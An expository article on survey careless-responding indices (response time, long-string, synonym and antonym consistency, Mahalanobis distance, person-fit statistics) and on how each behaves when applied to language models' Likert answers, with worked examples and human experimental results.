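# Careless-Responding Indices Applied to Language Models' Likert Answers

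## What careless responding is, and what counts as a stable opinion

Careless responding means answering a questionnaire without adequately reading or processing its items. It has worried psychologists and survey researchers for decades, because random answers look much like anyone else's. To find careless respondents, they have developed statistical indices that use only the answers and look for contradictions between related items, long runs of the same answer, and rare combinations of answers. More recently, researchers have begun giving the same questionnaires to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The indices can be calculated in the same way for a model's answers, but interpreting the results depends on distinctions that survey researchers drew long before language models existed.

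### Items, keys and scores

Most of these questionnaires consist of Likert items, statements that a respondent rates on an ordered scale, for example from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Two of the examples in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) come from a scale for neuroticism, the tendency to worry and get upset. "I worry about things" is forward-keyed because agreeing with it indicates more neuroticism, while "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed because agreeing with it indicates less.

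The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public collection of such statements, gives the usual scoring rule. A forward-keyed answer keeps its number, and a reverse-keyed answer is subtracted from six, so 5 becomes 1 and 4 becomes 2. The scale score is the sum. The IPIP scale runs from "Very Inaccurate" to "Very Accurate" as a description of oneself, but the arithmetic is the same.

Someone who worries constantly and loses their temper easily might answer 5 and 1. Flipping the second answer gives a score of 5 + 5 = 10, the maximum for two items. A placid person who answers 1 and 5 scores 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who answers 4 both times scores 4 + 2 = 6, exactly the middle. Answering 5 twice or 1 twice also gives 6, because the two answers cancel out once one is flipped. So on a balanced scale, one with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, a person who gives the same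 answer throughout always scores exactly in the middle. The pattern is visible only in their answers before flipping. Reverse-key inconsistency means giving contradictory answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items in this way.

A single pair of seemingly contradictory answers is weak evidence of careless responding. Many people worry all day but stay calm in front of others, and they can accurately answer 4 to both items. Contradictions become more informative when they occur across many pairs.

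### Why people answer carelessly

Careless responding is also commonly called insufficient effort responding. Bowling, Huang and DeSimone (2025), in *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments*, estimate that 5% to 15% of survey responses show a notable amount of it, and that far more people are careless for part of a survey. Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026), in *More than just noise*, report a wider range of published estimates, from 3% to 46%, depending on the sample and the detection method. In their own sample of 1,112 Turkish university students, 126 (about 11%) failed to choose "Neutral" on an item that told them to.

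Much of this comes from satisficing, which means giving a merely good-enough answer to save mental effort. To answer an item properly, a respondent has to read it, recall something relevant, form a judgement and match that judgement to a response option. A tired respondent may do all of this sloppily, while a very tired one skips the recall and judgement and picks whatever looks defensible, such as the neutral point or "agree". Reverse-keyed items are affected most because, as Ertuna and colleagues point out, respondents need an extra step to work out which way the statement points.

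People who admit to careless answering mention boredom, fatigue and being in a hurry. Long questionnaires make it worse, and so does having little personal stake in the survey, as when students take part for course credit or employees are given repeated staff surveys. *The Impact of Individual Factors on Careless Responding* (2025) cites work on paid online participants, who often try to earn their fee with as little time and effort as possible. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (2026) describes a small study in which people who had filled in the same measures for months told interviewers that they coped with the burden by answering quickly. Carelessness also comes and goes within one person, even within one sitting, so many researchers treat it more as a passing state than as a character trait.

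Careless answers can look quite different from one another. Denison and Wiernik (2022), in *Careless Response Processes are Heterogeneous*, separate answers that are too consistent (the same box all the way down, or a pattern such as 1, 2, 1, 2) from answers that are too inconsistent, which researchers loosely call random. They also distinguish careless answers from faked ones. Both make the data invalid, but only faked answers depend on what the items say. For example, a job applicant who pretends to be unflappable has to read "I keep my cool" to know that agreeing will help.

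### Four conditions that produce odd answers

Inattention is the obvious explanation for a strange set of answers. If the respondent has not taken in the statements, their answers carry no information about worry or calm, whether they are a 4 and a 4 or a 5 and a 2.

Response bias, unlike careless responding, is a tendency towards one end of the scale, or towards one labelled option, whatever the item says. The best-known case is acquiescence, a tendency to agree. A biased respondent may read every word. For example, a fairly anxious woman might, without any bias, answer 4 to "I worry about things" and 2 to "I keep my cool". If she shifts every answer one point towards agreement, she gives 5 and 3. The two-point gap between her answers still reflects her anxiety. Meyer and colleagues separate the trait from the bias by using the fact that the trait moves answers to the two items in opposite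 directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction.

Respondents who misunderstand an item sincerely answer the wrong question. A reader with limited English may think that "keeping one's cool" is about being fashionable, and another may miss a "not" in a longer sentence. These errors are tied to particular items, and the person will probably make the same one if asked again next week.

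Finally, a respondent may read and understand the statement but have no opinion. This is quite likely if the statement is about what role the government should have in supplying electricity, but unlikely if it is about how much the respondent worries, which most people know. If the form offers five boxes and no "don't know", the respondent will usually tick one anyway.

These conditions overlap in practice. Someone without an opinion has good reason to satisfice, and agreeing is an easy, polite way to do it, so a missing opinion can look like acquiescence in the data. This makes missing opinions hard to diagnose from a single questionnaire, and the classic evidence for them comes from asking people the same questions again.

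### Non-attitudes, and a reply

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that large parts of the American public had no meaningful beliefs on issues that politicians had fought over for years. Researchers now call such people's answers non-attitudes. His evidence came from a panel survey in which the same people answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the ten in twenty expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

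The pattern across all three interviews was more informative. If people had been changing their minds gradually, their 1960 answers should have been easier to predict from their 1958 answers than from their 1956 answers, but they were not. Converse proposed that the public divides into a hard core with a fixed position and a remainder whose answers are statistically random. On that model, thirteen in twenty people landing on the same side implies that roughly 30% hold a real position. The other 70% guess, and half of them land on the same side by luck. He tested the model on the question where he most expected it to hold, about government and private enterprise in housing and electric power, and the fit was almost perfect. It fitted other questions less well, so applying the division to them is more of an extrapolation.

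Converse saw that, under the model, a quarter of the people who guess between two sides will give the same answer in all three interviews, which makes their answers indistinguishable from those of people with convictions.

Critics attributed the instability to measurement error. They argued that people have true attitudes that hardly change, but vague questions make it difficult to map those attitudes onto the options. Converse's partial answer was that people who had volunteered a concern about an issue elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers to the same questions, which vague wording alone would not explain.

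Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, rejected both accounts. They agreed that answers are unstable. In two of their examples, with interviews six months apart in 1980, only 45% to 55% of people gave the same answer twice, compared with about 30% expected by chance. But they thought the usual cause was ambivalence. In their model, most people hold opposing considerations, or reasons to favour one side, on most issues. A question brings some of these to mind, partly by chance, and those the person has thought about recently are more likely to come up. The answer is an average of the considerations that come to mind.

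One of their respondents, a teacher, emphatically wanted more government spending in May because the schools were in crisis. A month later the same teacher wanted spending cut because government had grown too big, and did not mention schools. The teacher seems to have had something in mind both times. Such conflict was common, and about three quarters of people showed some sign of it when interviewers had them stop and discuss an issue before answering. The model also explains why earlier questions affect answers so much. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans were willing to admit communist reporters to the United States, compared with 73% of those who had first answered a question about letting American reporters into Russia.

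An unstable answer may mean that the respondent has no opinion, as Converse thought, or that they have conflicting views. Repeating the question does not show which is true. Zaller and Feldman's direct evidence for ambivalence came from letting people talk. Zaller later wrote that the fuller version of their model leaves out some less conventional attitudes that are harder to shape.

In questionnaire answers, a stable opinion is a position that a respondent gives again when the same question is repeated, reworded or reordered. A position is the respondent's view after allowing for keying, so agreeing that taxes are too high and disagreeing that they are too low count as the same one. Repeating a question filters out most guessing, but it doesn't detect a person who always ticks 4. Rewording an item so that agreement means the opposite exposes that habit. Reordering the options or the questions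 catches people who favour the first box or are influenced by whatever came just before.

This test assesses behaviour and doesn't determine what goes on inside the respondent. It is also strict enough that the teacher fails it on government spending, despite caring a great deal about schools.

### How a language model fills in a questionnaire

A researcher who questions a model has to make several choices that hardly arise with people, including how much the model can see. In a fresh context, each item goes into a new conversation, so the model can't see its earlier answers. Meyer and colleagues did this with all 300 items of a personality inventory. The researcher can instead paste in the whole questionnaire at once or continue one long conversation, which is closer to what a person experiences. This choice matters for the indices because in a single conversation a model can copy its last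 answer or keep its answers consistent. In fresh contexts it can do neither, so a run of twenty identical answers appears only when the researcher later puts the answers in order.

Researchers also have to choose how to get a rating from the model. They can let it reply in free text and use a program to extract the rating, or they can restrict the output to the permitted ratings. If they have access to the model's internals, they can skip the reply and read the probability that the model assigns to each option, say 45% for "4" and 40% for "2". Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, describe a less direct technique that some market researchers use. The model writes an opinion in its own words, which is then placed on the scale by measuring how close its meaning is to a set of reference statements.

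Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters the reply. At temperature 0 the model always gives its most probable answer, and at 1 it draws answers in proportion to their probabilities. In the example above, where "4" has a probability of 45% and "2" has 40%, a model at temperature 0 will answer "4" every time and seem to hold a firm opinion. At temperature 1 it will answer "2" almost as often as "4". Repeating the question at temperature 0 therefore tests very little. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten models rate more than 100,000 words on scales such as concreteness, collecting five answers per word at temperature 1 and a further set at 0. To get a bare number, they also switched off or turned down the step-by-step reasoning that some models write out before replying. A model that first sets out arguments on both sides is doing a somewhat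 different task.

The last choice is who the model answers as. It can answer in its default character, as the assistant its developers trained, or the instructions can assign it a persona, such as a retired nurse in Portugal with given political views. A model answering as a persona is a synthetic respondent. Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the recorded attributes of one real participant in the European Social Survey.

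What counts as one respondent therefore depends on the study design. For Kriegmair and Wulff, and for Meyer and colleagues, a respondent is a model, so 56 models make a sample of 56, and each model's answers are collected from separate conversations. If a researcher instead runs the whole questionnaire a hundred times on one model and treats every run as a respondent, the runs differ only through random sampling. With personas, a respondent is a model together with a description, and asking the same persona again serves as a second interview. Statistics that compare respondents therefore measure different things in different designs. Cronbach's alpha, the usual summary of internal consistency (how strongly the items of a scale vary together), describes differences between models when each respondent is a model, but sampling noise when each respondent is a run of the same model.

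The usual causes of carelessness don't straightforwardly apply to a language model, which does not hurry or tire and processes the full text of every item. But an item's content may still not determine the answer, and Denison and Wiernik's definition of careless responding depends on whether it does. Even people can give odd answers while paying attention. Denison and Wiernik discuss an experiment that told participants to give the opposite of their true answers. Participants had to attend to each statement to reverse it, yet measures of inconsistency still flagged them. Survey researchers infer inattention from contradictory or monotonous answers, which is often reasonable when the respondent is a bored student. It is less clear what they can infer from such answers when the respondent is a model that processes every item and may hold no position on any of them.

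## How the indices are calculated and what each one assumes

Researchers can calculate most careless-responding indices from completed answer sheets, even if they did not plan to when they designed the survey. *Careless responding detection revisited* (Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues, 2024) compares fourteen of these indices and sorts them into three groups, based on whether they measure how fast someone answered, how little the answers vary, or how poorly the answers fit with each other or with other people's answers.

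### Four answer sheets

Suppose a questionnaire measures neuroticism with eight items on a scale from 1 to 5. The odd-numbered items are forward-keyed, like "I worry about things", and the even-numbered ones are reverse-keyed, like "I keep my cool". Respondent A is careful and fairly anxious. B answers 4 to every item. C agrees with almost everything but varies how strongly. D fills in two forms of the questionnaire, and the second form rewords each statement without changing its meaning or keying. D's answers match A's on the first form but not on the second.

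| Sheet | Answers | Longest run | Response variability | Mean pair gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 2 5 2 4 1 4 2 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.5 |
| B | 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 4 5 4 3 5 4 4 5 | 2 | 0.71 | 2.5 |
| D, first form | 4 2 5 2 4 1 4 2 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.5 |
| D, reworded form | 2 4 1 4 2 5 2 4 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.5 |

The pair gap is the difference between the answer to a forward-keyed item and the flipped answer to the reverse-keyed item after it. A's first pair is 4 and 2, which becomes 4 and 4, so the gap is 0. C's first pair is 4 and 5, which becomes 4 and 1, so the gap is 3. The table shows the average over the four pairs. The pair gap is a simplified version of the published consistency indices, which need longer questionnaires.

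B fails every check. C passes the run check, since two 4s in a row are not unusual, but its pair gap is larger than B's. B and C both have a scale score of 24, the middle of the range. D passes every check on each form, but its scale score drops from 34 (very anxious) to 14 (very calm) between forms. No index in the table can detect this change, because each one uses a single form.

### Response time

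The simplest index is the average time per item, and low values suggest careless responding. Its one assumption is that nobody can complete a survey validly in less than some minimum time (Curran, 2016, *Methods for the detection of carelessly invalid responses in survey data*). Researchers set the cut-off by estimating how fast anyone could read the items, or by looking at the distribution of times.

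A time below the cut-off is good evidence that the respondent did not read the item. A longer time is ambiguous, because the respondent may have been thinking or looking at their phone. Attentive people also answer faster when they are sure, so a very anxious person might agree with "I worry about things" almost at once. Ulitzsch, Pohl and colleagues (2025), in *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model*, replace the fixed cut-off with a statistical model that accounts for this. In their model, the logarithm of an attentive response time depends on the item, the person's general speed, and the distance between the person's trait level and the level at which the item separates people. Careless times come from one distribution that is the same for every person and item. Using time means researchers don't have to guess what pattern the careless answers will form.

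For a language model, response time mostly reflects the hardware, the server's load, and how much text the model writes before its rating. Step-by-step reasoning takes longer, but the researcher often decides whether to switch it on. The same model could give the same 300 answers in a minute on one machine and an hour on another.

### Long runs and low variability

The long-string index is the length of the longest run of identical consecutive answers, and a high value can indicate careless responding. Biemann, Koch-Bayram and colleagues give the example 1-1-1-1-1-2-2 in *Using Markov Chains to Detect Careless Responding in Survey Research*. It has a run of five and a run of two, so its long-string index is 5. Some researchers instead use the average run length, which is 3.5 in this example.

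The index assumes that careless people give the same answer to every item and that attentive people have some reason not to. If every item were forward-keyed and about worry, an extremely anxious person could honestly answer 5 throughout. Ulitzsch and colleagues therefore note that the questionnaire has to mix keying directions or traits. Even then, the index misses careless respondents who zigzag between answer options.

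Biemann and colleagues designed another index, Laz.R, to catch zigzags. It measures how well each answer predicts the next:

Laz.R = Σ pᵢⱼ nᵢⱼ / (N − 1)

Here N is the number of items, nᵢⱼ is how often answer j directly follows answer i, and pᵢⱼ is the share of all moves from i that go to j. High values are suspicious, and sheet B has the maximum of 1. Their invented respondent John, who answers 50 four-option items in the pattern 1-2-3-4-3-2-1 and so on, scores 0.67, though his longest run of identical answers is only 1. Sheet A also scores 0.67. Its keying alternates, so an anxious person's careful answers alternate too, and seven moves are too few to distinguish those answers from a careless zigzag. The index needs a long questionnaire whose keying does not follow a simple pattern.

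Response variability is the standard deviation of one respondent's answers:

s = √[ Σ(x − x̄)² / (k − 1) ]

Here x is each answer, x̄ is the respondent's average answer and k is the number of items. Researchers disagree about whether low or high variability is suspicious. *Procedures for Computing Indices of Careless Responding* (Yentes and Wilhelm, 2023), the manual for a package in the statistics software R, cites one team that flags low values as a sign of straight-lining and another that flags high values as a sign of random answering. The package can also calculate variability separately for each part of the questionnaire, in case someone stopped paying attention towards the end.

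Reverse-keyed answers help explain the disagreement. In the answers as given, variability is 1.41 for A, 0 for B and 0.71 for C. After flipping the reverse-keyed answers, it is 0.46, 1.07 and 1.51, so all three change rank. Low variability before flipping picks out B and high variability after flipping picks out C, but neither proves carelessness. An attentive person with mild views might answer 3 3 2 3 3 3 4 3, which also has low variability.

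With a model, both indices also depend on how the researcher obtains the rating. At temperature 0, a slight preference for "4" on every item produces all 4s. If the researcher instead averages the possible ratings, weighted by the model's probabilities, the same preferences might produce 3.61, 3.58 and 3.64. No two of these are identical, so the longest run is 1, and the variability is tiny.

### How long a run to expect by chance

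When each item is asked in a fresh context, the longest run depends partly on how the researcher orders the answers. Listing A's forward-keyed items first gives 4 5 4 4 2 2 1 2, which raises the longest run from 1 to 2 without changing any answers. A long run from fresh contexts can therefore only mean that one answer is common, not that the model kept repeating its previous answer.

How common it has to be follows from an argument about coin tosses in Schilling (1994), in *Long Run Predictions*. Suppose that a model gives its favourite answer with probability p on each of n items, independently. It gives some other answer about n(1 − p) times, and a new run of the favourite can start after each of these. A share p of those starting points leads to a run of at least one, a share p² to a run of at least two, and a share pᴿ to a run of at least R. The longest run is roughly the length at which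 the expected number of such runs falls to one, so n(1 − p)pᴿ = 1. Solving for R gives:

R = log(n(1 − p)) / log(1/p)

For 300 items, R is about 3 when the favourite answer has a probability of 0.2, about 9 at 0.6, and about 18 at 0.8. If all five answers are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.2, and the longest run of any answer is about 4, slightly longer than R.

These are typical values, and the longest run varies a lot around them. Gordon, Schilling and Waterman (1986), in *An Extreme Value Theory for Long Head Runs*, derived the average more precisely by adding 0.577/ln(1/p) − 1/2 to Schilling's formula, which raises the 9 to about 10 and the 18 to about 20. Their variance formula gives standard deviations of roughly 2.5 and 6, so a longest run of 28 would not be unusual for a model that answers "4" four times out of five. These figures are still approximate for a questionnaire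 of 300 items. *Longest runs in coin tossing* compares the large-sample formulas with exact results and finds them poor up to about 250 tosses and practically exact from about 3,000.

A real model's probabilities also vary from item to item. It may almost always agree with flattering statements and rarely with unflattering ones, so its runs of identical answers depend on how the questionnaire mixes the two. Shuffling the items many times and recounting the runs corrects for this by showing what runs the model's answers produce in an arbitrary order.

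The calculation is more useful when the model answers every item in one conversation. A run of identical answers much longer than those in the shuffled data then suggests that the order mattered. But the questionnaire could also have caused the run by placing similar items together. Asking each item in a fresh context and arranging the answers in the original order helps separate these explanations.

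### Contradictions within one sheet

Psychometric synonyms are pairs of items that people tend to answer alike, and psychometric antonyms are pairs that they tend to answer in opposite ways. Researchers find the pairs in the data, usually by taking those whose correlation across respondents is above 0.60 for synonyms or below −0.60 for antonyms. Goldammer and colleagues recommend getting them from people who are known to have answered carefully. Then, for each respondent, the researcher lists the answers to the first item of every pair (a) and to the second item of every pair (b) and correlates the two lists:

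r = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √[ Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(b − b̄)² ]

Careless responding may show up as a low correlation between answers to synonym pairs, or as a high correlation between answers to antonym pairs if nobody has already flipped the reverse-keyed answers. Both indices assume that an attentive person answers consistently when two items ask nearly the same thing.

Even-odd consistency applies the same idea to whole scales. The researcher flips the reverse-keyed answers, averages the odd-numbered and even-numbered items of each scale separately, and correlates the odd averages with the even averages across scales. A low correlation suggests careless responding. For example, someone's odd and even averages might be 4.5 and 4.0 for worry, 2.0 and 2.5 for sociability, and 3.5 and 3.0 for orderliness. The correlation is 0.95, because both halves put the three traits in the same order. The method needs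 at least three scales. Goldammer and colleagues repeat the calculation over many random splits, so that the result doesn't depend on one arbitrary division.

These correlations work only if the respondent's answers differ from pair to pair for a real reason, such as being high on one trait and low on another. The four sheets measure only one trait, so treating their forward and reverse items as antonym pairs gives misleading results. Careful A gets a correlation of +0.33, which is suspicious, while C gets −0.17, which looks better. A's forward answers (4 5 4 4) are high and the matching reverse answers (2 2 1 2) are low, but a correlation subtracts each list's average and uses only the small differences that remain. The pair gap keeps the difference in level, so it correctly rates A as more careful than C.

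The correlation is undefined for sheet B because every answer equals the average, which makes the formula zero divided by zero. This is rare in people, but Goldammer and colleagues could not calculate the antonym index for three participants in their first experiment because one of the lists had no variation. They filled the gaps with statistical estimates. When a synonym score is undefined, Yentes and Wilhelm's package retries with another random sample, but this can't help if all the answers are the same.

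With models, the undefined cases can matter most. Five of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested gave the same answer to all 300 items. A researcher who calculated a synonym index and dropped the undefined values would remove exactly these five, the clearest cases of answers that don't depend on what the items say.

Finding the pairs is also a problem. Meyer and colleagues found that some models favour high numbers and others low ones, whatever the item says. "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" can therefore correlate positively across models, and the usual procedure could then list them as synonyms. Researchers can avoid this by taking the pairs from human data or by using what Curran calls semantic pairs, which are chosen for their meaning, like "happy" and "sad". Either way, they assume that statements that are opposites for people should also be opposites for a model.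 This seems reasonable for worry and calm, but less so for items about sleeping badly or enjoying parties.

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) measures consistency without needing a sample to identify item pairs. The researchers put all of one model's item scores on a common scale, calculate how much the scores vary within each trait, and average over traits. A low value means that items about the same trait received similar scores. To compare this value with chance, they randomly reassign the items to traits 1,000 times and count how often the result is at least as low. They also note that a model may be consistent because it recognises the wording of a well-known questionnaire. This is less likely with human respondents, since few have read the personality literature.

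### Distance from other respondents

Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a whole set of answers is compared with a sample, and high values are suspicious. With x for one respondent's answers, m for the sample's average answers and S for the covariance matrix, a table of how much each item varies and how each pair of items varies together, the formula is:

D² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

A two-item example shows what the matrix adds. Suppose worry and calm each average 3 in the sample, with a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of −0.6. One respondent answers 4 and 2, and another answers 4 and 4. Both are one point from the average on each item, but D² is 1.25 for the first and 5 for the second, because people who worry a lot seldom say they are calm.

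The method assumes that most respondents are attentive and that careless answers stand out from theirs. Someone who answers 3 to both items without reading them has a distance of zero, and Ulitzsch and colleagues warn that the index misses careless answers scattered around the midpoint. It can also flag honest people whose answers are unusual. The result depends on who else is in the sample, so the order of the checks matters. Curran recommends applying several indices one after another and removing the most extreme respondents each time. Ulitzsch and colleagues note that removing the straight-liners first can change who counts as an outlier afterwards.

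The calculation often fails for models because it requires the inverse of S, which doesn't exist when there are fewer respondents than items. Meyer and colleagues' 56 models can differ from their average in at most 55 independent ways, but inverting the matrix for 300 items requires 300. Statistical software can use a generalised inverse instead, but with so few respondents this puts almost all of them at exactly the same distance, which makes it useless for finding outliers. Running one model thousands of times would provide enough rows, but the matrix would then describe that model's sampling noise, and at temperature 0 there might be none.

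The researcher could instead calculate the distance on a few scale scores, but this loses the contradictions between individual items. Another option is to estimate m and S from human answers. Meyer and colleagues have a human reference sample of 20,993, which is easily large enough, but the distance then measures how unusual the answers would be for a person. A model that consistently rejects every statement that assumes the respondent has a body might be very far from the human average, even though its answers depend closely on what the items say.

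### Person fit

A person-fit statistic starts from a statistical model of the questionnaire, which gives the probability of each answer for someone with a given level of the trait. Suppose a questionnaire has three agree-or-disagree statements about worry, ordered from mildest to most severe, and a moderately anxious person has probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 of agreeing with them. The probability of agreeing with the two milder statements and rejecting the most severe one is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32. The probability of rejecting the mildest and agreeing with the other two is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02.

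The standardised log-likelihood, lz, turns this into a score. With l for the logarithm of the probability of the actual answers:

lz = (l − expected l) / (standard deviation of l)

In the example, the expected l is −1.69 and the standard deviation is 0.78. The sensible pattern has an l of −1.14, so its lz is 0.71. The odd pattern has an l of −3.91 and an lz of −2.83. Low lz values are suspicious, and researchers often use −2 as a rough cutoff.

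Infit measures how far the answers are from what the statistical model predicts. Linacre and Wright (1994), in *Dichotomous Infit and Outfit Mean-Square Fit Statistics*, give the formula:

infit = Σ(X − E)² / Σσ²

X is the answer (1 for agree, 0 for disagree), E is its expected value and σ² is its expected variance. An infit of 1 means the answers are about as variable as predicted. The sensible pattern has an infit of 0.58 and the odd one has an infit of 2.68, but three items are far too few for either value to be reliable. A related statistic, outfit, divides each squared difference by its own variance before averaging, which gives more weight to surprising answers on very easy or very hard items. In one example, a respondent gets the easiest of sixteen test questions wrong but otherwise performs as expected, which gives an outfit of 3.8 and an infit of 1.0.

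High infit is the usual warning sign of carelessness. Wright and Masters (1990), in *Computation of OUTFIT and INFIT Statistics*, interpret values above 1 as noise that the statistical model does not account for and values below 1 as answers that are too predictable. A simpler method does not use the probabilities. It counts Guttman errors, which occur when someone rejects a popular statement but accepts a less popular one. The odd pattern has two errors and the sensible pattern has none.

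For Likert items, the statistical model gives a probability for every rating. Linacre (1997), in *Lz - An All-Purpose Person Fit Statistic?*, tested infit and lz on made-up answers to twenty items with four options. Random answers had an infit of 2.99 and an lz of −6.73, so both statistics flagged them easily. Identical middling answers to all twenty items had an infit of 0.85, inside the range of 0.7 to 1.3 that he treats as typical, and an lz of −2.06, just over the limit. Straight-lining is easier to detect on a balanced scale, because flipping the reverse-keyed answers turns B's row of 4s into 4 2 4 2 4 2 4 2. Linacre's comparable string, which alternates between the two middle options, had an infit of 1.50 and an lz of −3.73.

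Both statistics assume that the statistical model is right for the respondent. Researchers usually estimate the model's probabilities from many people, so applying them to a language model raises the same problem as using human norms for Mahalanobis distance. The expected values of both statistics also include the random variation that people normally show, whereas a language model's answers at temperature 0 have none. Linacre's string of most likely answers had an infit of only 0.31. A language model whose preferences exactly matched the human probabilities could get a similarly low infit at temperature 0 and look "too predictable" only because of that setting.

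### Missing answers and repeated items

Most of these calculations also assume a nearly complete set of answers, which language models don't always provide. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), Gemini-2.5-Flash returned "NA" instead of a rating 16.84% of the time, compared with 1.94% for the smaller Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. Every model did this more often in English than in Chinese. If the gap is deleted, the answers 4 4 NA 4 4 become a run of four, but if the gap breaks the run, the longest run is two. A missing answer also removes every synonym or antonym pair that contains the item. The researchers argue against treating these replies as ordinary missing data, because how often a model declines to answer, and on which items, is part of its behaviour.

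Sheet D's problem remains even when nothing is missing, and the only way to detect it is to ask again. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) analysed a large collection of model answers, including three items that 50 models had answered twice with identical prompts. The two answers matched exactly in 70.5% of the 139 usable pairs. Another 35 items appeared in more than one questionnaire with the same response scale. Each model's average answer to these items in one round correlated at 0.915 with its average in the other, across models. Most of these models were therefore unlike D, whose average position reversed completely. Their individual answers changed fairly often, but their overall tendency to give higher or lower ratings than other models stayed much the same. That tendency could come from a stable position or from a stable preference for one end of the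 scale.

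## Experiments with people: what the indices catch and miss

To test an index, researchers have to know who was careless. They can't tell this from completed answer sheets, so they create the carelessness themselves. Usually they tell some randomly chosen participants to answer without effort, while the others answer carefully. Another method, which favours different indices, is to give everyone items that nobody can read.

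### Telling people to be careless

*Detecting and Deterring Insufficient Effort Responding to Surveys* (Huang, Curran and colleagues, 2012) compared four indices in an experiment and an ordinary survey, with 725 undergraduates in total. It recommended response time, psychometric antonyms and individual reliability (a form of even-odd consistency), but not the long-string index. These three rarely flagged careful people but caught only a moderate share of the careless ones.

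Goldammer and colleagues ran five experiments, four of which produced usable results; in the other, the instructions to be careless did not work as intended. Two of the four used a total of 698 Swiss conscripts, who watched a five-minute video of an actor playing a candidate for non-commissioned officer and then rated his personality on 60 items. One group answered carefully, one was careless in the last third of the questionnaire, and one was careless throughout. The careless groups had to finish as quickly as possible without getting caught. The other two experiments each had 481 participants, recruited online, who described their own personality carefully and then immediately filled in the same questionnaire again. The second time, about half pretended to have no interest in it, with no penalty for doing so.

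The table gives the accuracy of all 14 indices as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen careless sheet scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen careful one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The first figure in each cell is for carelessness in the last third, and the second is for carelessness throughout. A dash means the index did no better than chance.

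| Index | Conscripts, two-way keying | Conscripts, one-way keying | Online, first experiment | Online, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-odd consistency, many random splits | 0.86 / 0.88 | 0.77 / 0.84 | 0.84 / 0.93 | 0.81 / 0.93 |
| Psychometric synonyms | 0.81 / 0.83 | 0.76 / 0.82 | 0.85 / 0.94 | 0.82 / 0.90 |
| Psychometric antonyms | 0.71 / 0.81 | 0.73 / 0.82 | 0.80 / 0.90 | 0.74 / 0.90 |
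| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 / 0.79 | 0.77 / 0.73 | 0.88 / 0.86 | 0.81 / 0.88 |
| Correlation with the sample's average answers | 0.78 / 0.85 | 0.76 / 0.86 | 0.77 / 0.94 | 0.70 / 0.91 |
| Guttman errors | 0.81 / 0.71 | 0.78 / 0.69 | 0.78 / 0.83 | 0.72 / 0.84 |
| Scalability (observed against expected Guttman errors) | 0.77 / 0.79 | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.73 / 0.70 | 0.71 / 0.73 |
| lz | 0.81 / 0.71 | 0.81 / 0.70 | 0.58 / 0.72 | – / 0.71 |
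| Infit | 0.79 / 0.65 | 0.75 / 0.64 | 0.58 / 0.69 | – / 0.66 |
| Outfit | 0.80 / 0.66 | 0.76 / 0.64 | 0.59 / 0.69 | – / 0.67 |
| Contribution to the misfit of a factor model | 0.72 / 0.67 | 0.74 / 0.78 | – / – | – / 0.64 |
| Response time | 0.68 / 0.87 | – / 0.85 | 0.69 / 0.91 | 0.68 / 0.92 |
| Long-string index | – / 0.64 | – / – | 0.58 / 0.70 | 0.59 / 0.69 |
| Response variability | – / 0.62 | – / – | – / 0.60 | – / 0.66 |

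The indices that look for contradictions within one person's answers did well in all the experiments, while the long-string index and response variability were among the weakest. Response time was much better at detecting people who were careless throughout than people who were careless for only part of the survey, probably because 40 careful answers dilute the effect of 20 careless ones on the average. Among the conscripts, lz, infit and outfit detected partial carelessness better than full carelessness. These statistics estimate the trait from the respondent's own answers, so perhaps the careful answers determined the estimate and the careless ones were then inconsistent with it. The online experiments did not show this advantage, and Goldammer and colleagues call the overall pattern inconclusive.

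The two conscript experiments also allow a rough test of keying, although the questionnaires differed in other ways too. No index's accuracy differed significantly between the two experiments. But when all the items for a trait were keyed in the same direction, the long-string index and response variability lost the little accuracy they had. Partly careless people even gave more varied answers than careful ones, so low variability was a misleading sign of partial carelessness.

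The conscripts saw one item per page. Goldammer and colleagues had also planned to compare this format with several items in a grid, but they report no result and leave the comparison to future research. The long-string index might do better with a grid, because a grid makes it easier to tick straight down a column.

The researchers also compared the indices with direct checks. The conscripts answered three bogus items, statements that almost nobody can truthfully agree with, such as "I have never brushed my teeth". Their AUC ranged from 0.62 to 0.83, and the better indices often outperformed them. The first online experiment used eight bogus items, which did much better, with an AUC of 0.89 for partial carelessness and 0.98 for full carelessness. The second used eight items with instructions to choose a particular option, and their AUC was 0.75 for partial and 0.84 for full carelessness.

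A researcher can't tell from an AUC how many careless people an index would catch. In the first conscript experiment, with a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of careful people, even-odd consistency caught 53% of the partly careless, and the bogus items caught 35%. A combination of all the effective indices caught 69%. Online, some combinations separated careless from careful sheets perfectly, but this result is probably too optimistic because the article describes no test of the same combinations on new participants. The researchers also used careful respondents as the norm for Mahalanobis distance, which is impossible in a real survey, where nobody knows who was careful.

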